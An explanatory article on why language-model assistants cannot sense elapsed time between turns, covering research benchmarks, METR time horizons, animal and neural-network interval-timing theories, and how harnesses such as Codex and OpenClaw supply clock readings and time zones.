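# How conversational AI systems keep track of elapsed time, and what happens when they get it wrong

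## What a conversational model can and cannot know about time

A conversational AI system answers written messages using a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of writing. The model has no internal clock. Its statements about today's date, the length of a pause or the duration of a job depend on clock readings that other software adds to its input, or on clues in the text. This mattered little when people mostly asked self-contained questions, but it matters more now that models run jobs lasting hours and resume conversations that began weeks ago.

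Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to convert a large archive of video files. The assistant starts the conversion in the background and says it should take about forty minutes. The user comes back three hours later and types "is it still running?" A colleague would look at the clock and guess that the job had finished. The assistant may well reply that it needs another half hour, because the model does no processing for this conversation between its last reply and the user's new message.

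### From one message to the next

The model receives text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for its next output. The context usually begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from whoever runs the service. The conversation so far follows as a series of turns, each of which is one message from the user or one response from the model.

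The model produces a single token from this context. The software adds the token to the end of the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the response is complete. In the example, the model also produces a tool call, which is a request for the harness to run a program or look something up. The harness starts the conversion, adds the program's first lines of output to the context and calls the model again. An agent is a language model running in a loop like this, where it can call tools and act on the results.

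Then the response ends and the computation stops. The model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns context into output, stay the same, and the hardware serves other users. When the new message arrives, the harness builds a new context from the stored conversation and the message's four words. The forty-minute estimate appears directly above the user's question, just as it would if the user had asked after ten seconds.

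*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes this cycle as an alternation between a "standby state" and an "active state", here called idle and active periods. An idle period leaves almost no trace in the context. The model can count the tokens in the user's next message, but the count is a poor guide to elapsed time, the time on an outside clock between two events, because one person may think for ten minutes before typing a short line and another may paste in several pages within a second. The model can estimate the length of an active period a little better because its own tokens accumulate in the context, and at a constant generation speed their number is proportional to elapsed time. Converting that number to seconds requires knowing the speed, which the context does not normally include.

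A model can also be idle partway through a response, because it computes nothing while a tool runs. A program with the same output adds the same text to the context whether it takes forty milliseconds or forty minutes, unless the program or the harness also records how long it took. An agent can therefore be idle for most of a long job while its context reads like uninterrupted work.

### The identical-text argument

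The video example is one case of a general argument. Write *c* for the context and *θ* for the weights. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and through them to each possible response *y*:

*p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *c*)

The software then draws a response at random according to these probabilities. The length of the user's absence, Δ, does not appear in the expression. It can affect the response only through *c*, which means that somebody or something has to put into the context a piece of text that would have been different after a different absence. Now take two conversations whose contexts match character for character, one with a pause of ten seconds and the other with a pause of ten days:

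P(*y* | *c*, Δ = 10 seconds) = P(*y* | *c*, Δ = 10 days) = *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *c*)

The two replies may still differ because they are sampled at random, but the difference carries no information about the pause. More reasoning before the answer does not help either, because the reasoning is also computed from the same *c*.

The weights may not stay fixed in practice. A provider might swap in a newer model during the ten days, which might change the reply, though the newer model would have no record of the pause either. A model can also make a good guess about the gap when the text contains a clue, such as a user writing "good morning" under a conversation about dinner. The argument implies only that a model cannot sense the gap without such a clue.

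An agent's accuracy is also limited when the text it sees does not show how much time has passed. Suppose the agent should answer from an earlier result after a short pause and check again after a long one. If it sees the same text in both cases, it checks with the same probability *p* in both. It is then right with probability 1 − *p* after the short pause and *p* after the long one, so the average of the two is one half for any *p*.

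Cheng, Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models account for elapsed time when deciding whether to call a tool. They wrote 1,864 conversations with the help of a language model and made three versions of each, with the same messages but a small, medium or large gap before the user's last question. Human annotators then judged whether the agent should call a tool or answer directly. Some of the last questions resemble "is it still running?", such as when a user whose flight booking went through comes back later and asks whether it still stands. The score averages a model's success rate on cases where annotators wanted a tool call and its success rate on cases where they wanted a direct answer, so guessing scores 50%. The models scored about 50% when they had no timestamps showing when each message was sent.

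The ceiling of one half is strict only for a single conversation that appears with both right answers. Across a whole dataset, a model could in principle do better by learning that share prices go out of date faster than building regulations. Cheng and colleagues left little room for this because they scaled the gaps to the subject, so a "large" gap in a trading scenario is far shorter than one in an archive.

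*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version of the setup. A simulated user has booked an event for a particular date, such as a medical check-up or a visa interview, and returns to the conversation to ask how to plan the evening. In the basic condition, the user returns one day before the event, 30 days after it or 120 days after it, and the prompt is "byte-identical" on all three dates. The agent can tell the dates apart only by calling a clock tool, so any systematic change in its advice must come from using that tool.

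The agents in this experiment did call the clock reliably, though many then failed to act on the reading. An agent decides whether to look at the clock before it has a reading, from text that is the same however much time has passed, so a long gap cannot prompt it to look. It can only have a habit of looking when a request seems to depend on the date, and that habit has to operate at the same rate after a minute as after a month.

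A model can also receive the time through channels other than text. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) fed the number of elapsed seconds directly into the internal activations of a small open model, with nothing about it in the prompt. The prompt described a situation, such as a stored result with a limited lifetime or a background job of known length, and the model had to pick the right action. It chose correctly 93% of the time with the number and 55% without it. When the experimenters shuffled the numbers among the test items, accuracy fell to 33%, lower than with no time at all, which means the model was following whatever value it received, right or wrong. Siavoshian and colleagues state that the model "does not measure time internally". With comparable training, an ordinary timestamp in the prompt raised accuracy to 99%. Models that receive a continuous stream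 of input have another channel, but the time still has to come from outside.

### Four questions about time

Discussions of whether a model "knows the time" tend to run together four questions that need different information.

| Question | In the video example | What an answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| What is the date and time now? | Is it past five o'clock? | One current clock reading |
| How long ago did something happen? | When did the conversion start, counting back from now? | The time of the event and a current reading |
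| How long did a task take? | How long did the conversion run? | Readings at the start and the end, or a logged duration |
| How long will a task take? | How long would a second archive need? | The amount of work and the speed of whatever does it, waits included |

The current date is the easiest fact about time to supply, since the software running the model can write it into the context in one line. The weights cannot contain it because training ended before anyone used the model. At best, the model can infer from them that it is now later than a certain point.

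A line in the system prompt giving today's date is often useless for working out how long ago something happened. If the messages carry no times, the model has no earlier time to compare with the date. If the line gives the day without the hour, the model cannot tell a ten-second pause from a three-hour one. A user who sees the assistant state the date correctly may reasonably but mistakenly assume that it can also tell how long the pause was.

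How long a task took is different from how long ago it began. Three hours have passed since the conversion started, but the conversion may have taken only thirty-eight minutes, and only an end time or a log would show that. When the task is the model's own writing, even the finished text does not show how long it took. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through an online service with network delay, or 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card. The tokens in the context are the same in every case, so a retrospective estimate, made after the task, is a guess about the deployment as much as about the work.

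A clock doesn't directly help with a forecast, an estimate made before the task, because there is nothing yet to time. The model needs some idea of how many tokens and tool calls the task will take and how fast each will run. Training text contains a great deal about how long tasks take people, but much less about how long they take a specific model on specific hardware. Garikaparthi found that leading models predicted minutes for work they finished in seconds. Records of earlier runs would be a better basis for forecasts, if the harness supplied them.

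The user's question, "is it still running?", asks about the state of a program, so it is not strictly any of the four. The conversion was forecast to take forty minutes and three hours have passed, so it is probably over, but it might have crashed after two minutes, or stalled. Su and colleagues make this distinction in their scoring. Once the date of an appointment has passed, the correct status is "passed-unresolved", since nothing on record shows whether the user attended. For the video job, the best response is to inspect the process with a tool call, which requires no clock. Elapsed time matters when checking is slow, costly or impossible, and the agent has to decide whether to rely on an old observation.

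### Time horizon and running time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports a widely quoted "time horizon" for leading models. A five-hour horizon does not imply that a model can work for five hours or has some grasp of how long five hours is, though the name may suggest either.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. It then runs an agent on each task several times and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time *t*. In its simple form,

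log-odds of success = *a* − *b* log *t*

and the 50% horizon is the *t* at which the log-odds are zero, or *e*<sup>*a*/*b*</sup>. Every duration in the calculation belongs to a person. The agent contributes only successes and failures.

METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, meaning that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled human that long. The 95% interval is wide, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AI barely rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, so a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is a smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

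The figures have since grown. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The model itself may take less time, since METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. METR scores agents on whether they complete the task, so an agent could reach the same time horizon without any information about how long it had been running. METR does not report exact running times because they vary greatly with the company serving the model and the details of the setup. A model trying to time its own work from the text alone faces the same variation, usually without being told which company or setup it is running on.

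## How animals, people and trained networks measure intervals

A rat can learn that food becomes available 40 seconds after a sound begins, and it will then press a lever most often at about that time. People do much the same when they leave soup on the stove and return at roughly the right moment without checking a clock. Psychologists call this ability to judge durations from seconds to minutes "interval timing". The assistant in the video example had no such ability when its user came back after three hours. Theories of interval timing divide a timer into parts, so we can use them to ask which parts a language model is missing.

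### The parts of an internal clock

The best-known account of interval timing is scalar expectancy theory, which the psychologist John Gibbon set out in *Scalar Expectancy Theory and Weber's Law in Animal Timing* (1977). Gibbon, Russell Church and Warren Meck later presented it as a model of an internal clock in a chapter of *Timing and Time Perception* (Gibbon and Allan, 1984). Their main example is an experiment in which the light in a rat's cage goes out for a while and a lever then slides in for five seconds. Pressing the lever brings food only if the darkness lasted a particular time, say four seconds. Trained rats press most often after four seconds of darkness, and less often as the period gets shorter or longer than that.

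The clock has these parts:

- A pacemaker emits pulses at an average rate λ.
- A switch lets the pulses through while the light is out. It closes slightly after the darkness begins and opens slightly after it ends, so for a dark period *T* it stays closed for *T* − *T*<sub>0</sub> on average, where *T*<sub>0</sub> is the difference between the two delays.
- An accumulator counts the pulses, and working memory holds the count for the current trial, which averages *m*<sub>T</sub> = λ(*T* − *T*<sub>0</sub>).
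- Reference memory keeps counts from earlier trials that ended in food. Storage can stretch or shrink a count by a factor *k*, so the remembered count for a rewarded duration *S* averages *m*\*<sub>S</sub> = *k*λ(*S* − *T*<sub>0</sub>).
- A comparator triggers a press when the two counts are close enough in relative terms:

|*m*<sub>T</sub> − *m*\*<sub>S</sub>| / *m*\*<sub>S</sub> < *b*

Suppose the pacemaker emits 10 pulses a second, the two delays are equal and *k* is 1. Four seconds of darkness leave a count of 40 in reference memory. With a threshold *b* of 0.25, the rat presses at counts between 30 and 50, or after 3 to 5 seconds of darkness. A rat rewarded at 8 seconds instead remembers a count of 80 and presses after 6 to 10 seconds.

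The window doubles because the comparator divides by the remembered count. When different groups of rats learned 2, 4 and 8 seconds, the spread of their responses widened with the target, and the three curves roughly coincided when plotted as fractions of the rewarded duration. These results do not fit a comparator with a fixed allowance, such as ten pulses either way, which Gibbon, Church and Meck also considered. A fixed allowance would keep the window at one second on each side for both rats.

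Bisection experiments also point to a comparison of ratios. The review *Time in mind* reports that rodents trained to tell a 3-second signal from a 12-second one treat about 6 seconds as the halfway point. Six is twice 3 and half of 12, whereas the ordinary average would be 7.5. A timer that used a logarithmic scale and compared durations by subtraction would also put the midpoint at 6, so the result does not show that the animal counts pulses.

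The storage factor *k* accounts for consistent timing errors in some animals. One rat that could earn food at 20 seconds pressed fastest at about 24 seconds, as expected if its reference memory held counts 20% too high.

Gibbon's 1977 version used a different comparison, which is where the theory's name gets the word "expectancy". A pigeon that can earn food once every fixed interval pauses after each meal, then starts pecking rapidly about two thirds of the way to the next. Let *x* be the bird's estimate of the interval, *t* the time so far and *H* the value of the food. The bird's expectancy is *H*/(*x* − *t*), which rises as the meal approaches. Pecking starts when the ratio of this to the initial expectancy, *H*/*x*, exceeds a threshold. *H* cancels, so the ratio is *x*/(*x* − *t*), and a threshold of 3 puts the start at two thirds of *x*. A larger meal should therefore not change when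 the bird starts pecking.

### Why errors grow in proportion

When an animal or a person times the same interval *T* over and over, the standard deviation of the results grows in proportion to the interval:

σ(*T*) = γ*T*

The standard deviation of time estimates grows in proportion to their mean, which is called the scalar property. The constant ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, γ, is the coefficient of variation. If a person's γ is 0.15, roughly two in three of their estimates fall within one standard deviation, which is about 1.5 seconds for a 10-second interval and about 9 seconds for a 60-second interval. According to *What is all the noise about in interval timing?*, this proportionality holds in the vast majority of species and procedures that researchers have tried.

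A plain pulse counter would do better than this on long intervals. Suppose the pulses arrive independently at a fixed average rate λ, which makes them a Poisson process. The count after *T* seconds has a mean of λ*T* and a variance of λ*T* as well. Dividing by λ to convert pulses into seconds gives

σ(*T*) = √(λ*T*) / λ = √(*T*/λ)

The Poisson counter's error grows only with the square root of the interval because stretches with too many pulses partly cancel stretches with too few. In the table, both kinds of timer start with the same error at 10 seconds, which requires the Poisson counter to run at about 4.4 pulses a second.

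| Interval | Standard deviation, scalar timer | Standard deviation, Poisson counter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 9 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 90 seconds | 11.6 seconds |

Gibbon checked the two predictions against the times at which pigeons began to peck. On a log-log plot of standard deviation against interval, a scalar timer gives a slope of 1 and a Poisson counter gives a slope of 0.5. The two birds with full published data had slopes of 1.11 and 1.19, over intervals that varied by a factor of nearly 100.

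To repair the counter, Gibbon, Church and Meck add errors that last for a whole trial. If the pacemaker happens to run 10% fast for an entire trial, every pulse in that trial is off in the same direction and nothing cancels. Random variation in the storage factor *k*, or in the threshold *b*, also produces errors in proportion to the interval. With a pacemaker whose rate varies between trials by a fraction γ, the variance in seconds is approximately

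σ² ≈ *T*/λ + γ²*T*²

plus a small constant for the switch. At 10 pulses a second and γ = 0.15, the two terms are equal at about 4.4 seconds. At 60 seconds the Poisson term contributes 6 and the proportional term 81, for a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. The Poisson noise is still there, but it no longer matters much.

*Timescale Invariance in the Pacemaker-Accumulator Family of Timing Models* describes the theory's ratio-based decision as its answer to the Poisson problem. But in the 1984 chapter, a ratio comparator with only Poisson noise still gave curves that were too narrow at long intervals. The theory also needs the proportional noise, which it assumes instead of deriving from anything more basic. Response curves also give little evidence of where the noise arises, since a drifting pacemaker and an unreliable memory produce much the same curve.

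The proportionality does not hold for very short intervals. Gibbon cites work on people in which variability stayed constant below about half a second, and *Timing Intervals Using Population Synchrony and Spike Timing Dependent Plasticity* also reports violations for short intervals.

### Timing an interval and remembering one

Rats in these experiments have a reason to time the signal, but people often have to judge how long something took without having expected the question. Psychologists call a judgment of duration prospective if the person knows beforehand that they will have to make it, and retrospective if they find out only afterwards. Both kinds concern an interval that has already passed, unlike the forecasts involved in the planning fallacy, which is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own work will take.

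*Prospective and retrospective duration judgments* (Block and Zakay, 1997) traces the modern research to a 1976 experiment by Hicks, Miller and Kinsbourne. Participants sorted playing cards for 42 seconds under rules of varying difficulty. People who knew they would have to judge the time (prospective judgment) gave shorter estimates the more information each card required them to process, while people who did not know (retrospective judgment) gave about the same estimate whatever the rule. Block later found the same pattern, but in a second experiment, doing several different kinds of task lengthened retrospective estimates and had no significant effect on prospective ones.

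One manipulation thus changed only the first kind of judgment and another changed only the second, which is hard to explain with a single process. The usual explanation of prospective timing is that a person divides attention between the task and the passage of time. A demanding task leaves less attention for time, so fewer pulses reach the clock's accumulator. In retrospective timing, a person instead reconstructs the duration from memory, and the more changes they remember, the longer the period seems.

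Block and Zakay combined 20 experiments that compared the two kinds of judgment directly, and found that prospective judgments were longer and varied less from person to person. Such experiments are slow to run because each participant can give only one retrospective judgment before the question stops being a surprise. *Cognitive Load Affects Duration Judgments* (Block, Hancock and Zakay, 2010), a larger analysis of 117 experiments, found that a heavier mental load shortens prospective judgments and lengthens retrospective ones. The lengthening did not appear in the card-sorting experiment and depends on the type of load, but its direction fits the memory explanation.

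### The pull towards the average

When people reproduce a mixture of intervals, they tend to make the short ones too long and the long ones too short, a bias called Vierordt's law after the nineteenth-century physiologist Karl von Vierordt. According to *Predictive Coding of Multisensory Timing* (2016), Mehrdad Jazayeri and Michael Shadlen showed in 2010 that this bias reduces the total error.

In one experiment, two flashes marked out an interval, and participants tried to reproduce it by pressing a key after the same amount of time had passed again. Each session drew its intervals from one of three overlapping ranges, which together ran from about half a second to 1.2 seconds and all included an interval of 0.85 seconds. Participants tended to reproduce that interval as too short when it was the longest in the session and too long when it was the shortest, so the error depended on the other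 intervals in the session as well as on the interval's own length.

Jazayeri and Shadlen's explanation uses Bayes' rule. A person has a noisy measurement *m* and some knowledge of how often each true duration *t* occurs, and combines them:

*p*(*t* | *m*) ∝ *p*(*m* | *t*) *p*(*t*)

The average of the resulting distribution is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. If both the measurement noise and the range of durations are roughly normal, that average is

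estimate = μ + *w*(*m* − μ), with *w* = σ<sub>p</sub>² / (σ<sub>p</sub>² + σ<sub>m</sub>²)

where μ and σ<sub>p</sub> are the mean and standard deviation of the durations in the session and σ<sub>m</sub> is the noise in the measurement.

Suppose a session's intervals average 14 seconds with a standard deviation of 4, and a person's coefficient of variation is 0.15. A measurement of 20 seconds has noise of 3 seconds, so the measurement's weight, *w*, is 16/25, or 0.64, and the estimate is 14 + 0.64 × 6, about 17.8 seconds. This pull of 2.2 seconds toward the mean reduces the expected error from 3 seconds to 2.4. A measurement of 8 seconds has noise of 1.2 seconds, so *w* is 0.92 and the estimate moves only half a second, to 8.5. The scalar property therefore predicts a stronger pull on long intervals, which is what Jazayeri and Shadlen found.

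A model that relied on each measurement alone produced no pull, and the one that used the Bayesian average fitted every participant best. People may not carry out this calculation, though, because a fixed curve that converts each measurement into an estimate would give the same answers, and the brain could learn such a curve from practice. The account does not depend on how the brain measures the interval, so it would work with any of the clocks below.

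### Timing without a central clock

Several rival theories do without the pacemaker and accumulator. In the striatal beat-frequency model, which Matthew Matell and Warren Meck proposed in 2000, many neurons in the cortex oscillate at different frequencies. A burst of dopamine at the start of an interval synchronizes them, and they then drift out of step, so a different set of neurons is near its peak at each later moment. If a reward arrives, a second burst strengthens the connections from the neurons near their peaks at that moment to cells in the striatum, a region deeper in the brain. Those cells then fire when the same pattern recurs. For example, three oscillators with periods of 2, 3 and 4 seconds that start together next peak together after 12 seconds. A cell that responds only when all three peak together can therefore mark 12 seconds without an accumulator.

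Another possibility is that the brain reads time from the changing state of a population of neurons. If the population goes through the same sequence of states after each signal, its current state shows how long ago the signal came. *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory* (Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj, 2025) reviews recordings of two such patterns in the hippocampus, prefrontal cortex and striatum. Some neurons steadily raise or lower their firing rate after a signal. Others, known as time cells, fire one after another, each for a limited period.

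Time cells that peak later also fire for longer, in proportion to their peak time, so the population's precision falls as the scalar property requires. Kabir and colleagues show how a network can produce this pattern without a pacemaker. Units in one layer respond to a signal and then decay at a wide range of rates, and units in a second layer combine these responses and peak in sequence. Each peak has a coefficient of variation of 1/√(*k* + 1), where *k* is a network setting unrelated to the storage factor. A *k* of about 43 would give the 0.15 of the earlier example for every interval the network covers.

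An animal might also tell the time from its own behaviour. *Rationalizing Decision-Making* presents the behavioural theory of timing as a major competitor to scalar expectancy theory. On this view, a signal sets off a stereotyped sequence of states, and the animal judges the time by how far it has moved through the sequence. Something like a pacemaker still drives the sequence, but there is no separate count.

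A noisy pacemaker and a row of widening time cells both produce the scalar property, so it cannot be used to choose between these theories. Recordings are more informative. The sequences and ramps found in several brain regions fit population timing more easily than a single all-purpose clock, although an accumulator would also look like a steadily rising neuron. The beat-frequency model predicts more specifically that cortical neurons keep their own frequencies whatever interval the animal has learned, and that only their alignment changes. Time cells fit population timing more naturally, but oscillators could still drive them. The constant variability below half a second suggests that different mechanisms may also serve different durations.

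### Networks that learn to time

Artificial networks can show which solutions are possible, because experimenters can read out every unit. In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained two agents this way on a version of Jazayeri and Shadlen's task. Each agent saw two cues on a simulated screen, between about 0.17 and 1.67 seconds apart, and then had to wait for the same interval before moving its gaze to a target. One agent was recurrent, meaning that it carried an internal state from one frame to the next, while the other chose each eye movement from the current frame alone.

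The recurrent agent became almost perfect and handled intervals that were not in its training. Its internal activity worked like a counter, rising from the first cue to the second, then falling back to its starting level over the same length of time. The agent did just as well when the recurrent part kept its random initial weights and only the rest of the network learned. This supports the idea behind population clocks, that a state that changes reliably may be enough to measure time if something downstream learns to read it.

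The memoryless agent also learned the task, though more slowly and less accurately. After the first cue it moved its gaze along a fixed path, so where it was looking when the second cue came depended on how much time had passed. That position served as a memory of the interval, and from it the agent followed another path that brought its gaze to the target at about the right moment. Deverett and colleagues compare this to rats that learned to time an interval by going through a fixed routine of movements, much as the behavioural theory predicts.

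This agent's errors partly resemble human ones. Its responses were biased towards the average, and the Bayesian model fitted them approximately, even though nobody had built such a calculation into the network. Its variability grew roughly as the interval to the power 0.7. That exponent is slightly nearer to the 0.5 of a Poisson counter than to the 1 of a scalar timer, although Deverett and colleagues call the result close to scalar. The comparison is loose because their fit also includes a constant term.

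*Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of clock, which developed on a different task. A recurrent agent watched a video one frame at a time and had to mark every fourth frame. Its internal units came to oscillate once every four frames, and the units that most influenced the marking action oscillated most strongly. The trained agent scored 5 out of 5 on a blank video and 4.35 on random frames, so it was not relying on the pictures. However, agents trained only on blank, constant or random frames never learned the task.

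Pednekar and colleagues compare this with the beat-frequency model but describe the parallel as exploratory. The network's units changed their frequency to match the target, whereas the model's neurons keep theirs and signal a time when their oscillations coincide. A rhythm suits an agent that must repeat the same interval without a break, while a counter is more useful to one that must copy a new interval on each trial. The targets were only two to five frames long, so the result is weak evidence of how a network would time minutes.

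*Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests agents on several timing tasks in a small simulated kitchen. The agent puts an onion in an oven that has a hidden timer, collects the soup and delivers it. In one task the soup takes a fixed time, from 4 to 24 steps, and checking early carries no penalty. An agent with no sense of time can check at every step, and the memoryless agent did roughly that. Recurrent agents with enough memory waited longer when the soup took longer, although they received no reward for waiting.

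The agents' timing did not fully match that of animals. None met all three tests for the scalar property: an average that follows the target accurately, a standard deviation proportional to the average, and a constant coefficient of variation. In a bisection task, the agent had to deliver the soup to one counter after a short cooking time and to another after a long one. The experimenters then tried times in between. The larger recurrent agents usually learned the task, with success rates between 75% and 100% among runs that delivered soup at all, against 8.3% for the memoryless agent. The recurrent agents' halfway points stayed near the geometric mean of the two times, as in the rodents that split 3 and 12 seconds at 6. In human experiments, the halfway point stays closer to the ordinary average. The difference can be large, since for cooking times of 2 and 32 steps the geometric mean is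 8 and the ordinary average is 17.

The memoryless agent's failure seems at odds with Deverett and colleagues' result. The difference may arise because an agent can mark time by moving its gaze along a long path across a screen, but has few distinct positions to use in a kitchen of about a dozen squares. The benchmark does not test this explanation. Kabir and colleagues found that even standard recurrent agents struggled when all the intervals in a task were stretched or compressed, while agents with the built-in sequence of widening time cells learned well across the whole range.

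### What is missing while a language model is idle

In all these accounts, a timer needs three things. The first is a process that runs in a regular way throughout the interval, such as a stream of pulses, a set of oscillations, a sequence of neural states or a path across a screen. The second is a memory of where that process stood at an earlier moment or on earlier occasions. The third is a way to compare the present state with that memory to produce a judgment or an action.

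None of the experiments above involved a language model, so applying this to language models is an inference. The stored conversation gives a turn-based model a form of memory, and the model can make comparisons while running, such as subtracting one written time from another. But it has no process that keeps running while it is idle. In terms of Gibbon's clock, the pacemaker stops when the response ends, so the count is the same after three hours as after ten seconds.

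The trained agents show that recurrence alone would not fix this. Their counters and rhythms track frames, which correspond to seconds only because they arrive at a steady rate. If an experimenter paused one of these agents for an hour between two frames, its internal state would not change and, like a language model, it would not detect that the hour had passed.

When people judge in retrospect how long an interval lasted, they rely on a record instead of a running count, as a conversational AI system does. But people keep forming memories during the interval, and form more when more happens, while the record of an idle conversation doesn't grow until the user writes again.

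## How clock readings reach a model

When the user writes again, the harness can read a clock and write the time into the context. It can put the date near the start, mark each message with its arrival time, or calculate the time since the previous one. For an agent that works for a long time between messages, it can also offer a clock as a tool or insert the time at regular intervals.

### A date at the start of the context

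The simplest clock reading is a line with today's date. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gained one in February 2026 through a code change titled *feat: add local date/timezone to turn environment context* (2026). The harness looks up the local date and time zone at the start of each turn and includes them in a short description of the user's computer. If either has changed, it adds an updated description to the conversation, so a session left open overnight does not continue with yesterday's date.

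The line gives the date but not the hour, so it stays the same after a fourteen-hour absence within one day but changes after a two-minute absence that spans midnight.

A date is also correct only for a particular place. Computers often keep time in UTC, the worldwide reference for local times. California is seven hours behind UTC in summer, so 9 p.m. on 4 June in California is 4 a.m. on 5 June in UTC. *Giving Codex CLI a Clock* describes a bug in Codex's desktop app, which gave the model the UTC date although the user's time zone was Los Angeles. If that user had asked at 9 p.m. on 4 June for a reminder "tomorrow", the model could easily have set it for 6 June instead of 5 June. The February code change also uses UTC when the harness cannot find the computer's time zone.

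Sometimes a model receives two dates that disagree. A developer reported a case in August 2026 under the title *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context*. The developer was in Bogotá, five hours behind UTC, and the system prompt gave the local time as 10:39 p.m. on Thursday 13 August. When asked for the date, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna answered correctly. When the developer made OpenAI's web search tool available and asked again, the model answered Friday 14 August, the UTC date, without running a search.

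OpenAI adds its own text when a developer attaches the tool, which had increased the input from 61 tokens to 4,497. When the developer asked about other dates in the context, the model quoted a sentence giving the UTC date. The developer tried marking the local time as authoritative and repeating it after the question, but neither helped. This is one developer's report, but the two requests differed only in whether the tool was attached, so the cause is fairly clear. In Bogotá, the same conflict would arise every evening from 7 p.m. to midnight, when the UTC date is a day ahead of the local date.

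### Times on individual messages

OpenClaw is an agent that people can message through apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. According to OpenClaw's *Date and time*, its harness puts the weekday, date and time in front of each incoming message by default. If the user in the video example requested the conversion at 2 p.m. and came back at 5 p.m., both times would be in the context, and the model could subtract one from the other to work out how long the user was away.

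A message's timestamp doesn't change, so it remains a good record of when the user wrote. It is less useful for telling the current time when an agent works for hours without receiving a new message. Three hours into such a job, the latest timestamp may still be the one on the original request.

Message times follow the time zone of the computer that runs OpenClaw unless someone changes the setting. Users can separately specify their own time zone, which goes into the system prompt. If they do this without changing the message setting, the model may have to convert between two time zones to interpret "this evening".

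OpenClaw also calculates the time since the previous message and writes it beside the timestamp, for example as "+30s". A community add-on for Codex, *codex-quiet-clock*, inserts a similar line, such as "Elapsed since previous user prompt: 20m 45s". The model then does not have to subtract one timestamp from another, but each figure covers only one interval. If the user had asked about something else at 4:55 p.m., the 5 p.m. message would be marked "+5m", although the conversion began three hours earlier. The model would have to add up the intervals or go back to the timestamps. Having the right times also does not guarantee a good decision. Cheng and colleagues found that timestamps alone do not fix agents' choices about when to call a tool.

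### Reminders and a clock tool in Codex

In June 2026 OpenAI added two ways for Codex to get the time while it works. One is a periodic reminder, which the OpenAI developer rka-oai (2026) describes in *current time reminders impl for system clock (2/n)*. The harness reads the clock just before it calls the model and writes the UTC time into the history, so reminders can arrive between the tool calls of a single turn. If the harness adds a reminder before every call to the model, the gap between two consecutive reminders is roughly the time the model spent writing a tool request plus the time the tool took to run.

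*Time-Aware Agents*, an article on the feature, lists three settings:

- `enabled` turns the reminders on. They are off by default.
- `reminder_interval_model_requests` sets how many calls to the model the harness makes from one reminder to the next.
- `clock_source` selects the clock, either the system clock of the computer running Codex or an external one.

The interval is a number of calls, so it does not limit how old a reading can get. Suppose the setting is 5 and every tool call takes 20 minutes. The model receives the time on its first call and next on its sixth, so on the fifth call its latest reading is at least 80 minutes old. A setting of 1 avoids this but adds more text to the context. The harness also adds a reminder after it replaces a long history with a summary, because the model might otherwise have no recent reading.

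The other addition is a tool, `clock.curr_time`, which returns the current UTC time to the second and is available only when the reminders are on. The model gets a reading only when it calls the tool, and, as with the clock in Su and colleagues' experiment, a long gap cannot prompt that call. The reminders arrive without the model requesting them.

The external clock is for setups in which another program controls the Codex session. In rka-oai (2026), *Add app-server current-time impl (3/n)*, the harness sends that program a `currentTime/read` request, and the program replies with the number of seconds since the start of 1970. For example, 1781717655 means 17:34:15 UTC on 17 June 2026. An external clock is useful when the other program's time is more reliable, and it would also let a developer test an agent with simulated time.

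If the harness can't read the clock, it stops the turn. *Time-Aware Agents* presents this as a safety feature, because an agent that has to deploy software within a certain hour should not guess the time. But a broken clock would also stop an agent whose task doesn't depend on the time, such as fixing a spelling mistake.

Both articles suggest using the external clock to give the model local time. This would cause errors, because a count of seconds has no time zone and the harness labels the result as UTC. If a program shifted the count by seven hours to match California, the model would receive a false UTC time. It is safer to leave the count unchanged and let the model convert the time in the reminder, using the time zone that Codex already supplies.

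The articles disagree about when users could get the feature. *Time-Aware Agents* places it in version 0.142.0, released on 22 June, while *Giving Codex CLI a Clock* describes it as limited to test versions of 0.151.0 at the end of August. Tech Dev Notes' release log supports the earlier date, at least for the code. Its *Codex CLI 0.142.0-alpha.2* (2026) records time reminders in a test version of 18 June, and its *Codex CLI 0.142.0-alpha.4* (2026) records the clock tool a day later. The sample settings file in OpenAI's *示例配置* (Chinese for "sample configuration") has an entry for token-budget reminders but none for time reminders, so many users probably don't know they can turn time reminders on.

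### Time zones and clock changes

A timestamp is ambiguous unless it includes a time zone or an offset, which is the difference between local time and UTC. The international standard ISO 8601 puts the year first and the offset last. For example, 2026-06-04T21:00-07:00 and 2026-06-05T04:00Z are the same moment, with "Z" standing for UTC. Time zone abbreviations are riskier. "CST", which appears in one of OpenClaw's examples, can mean standard time in Chicago or China, which are 14 hours apart.

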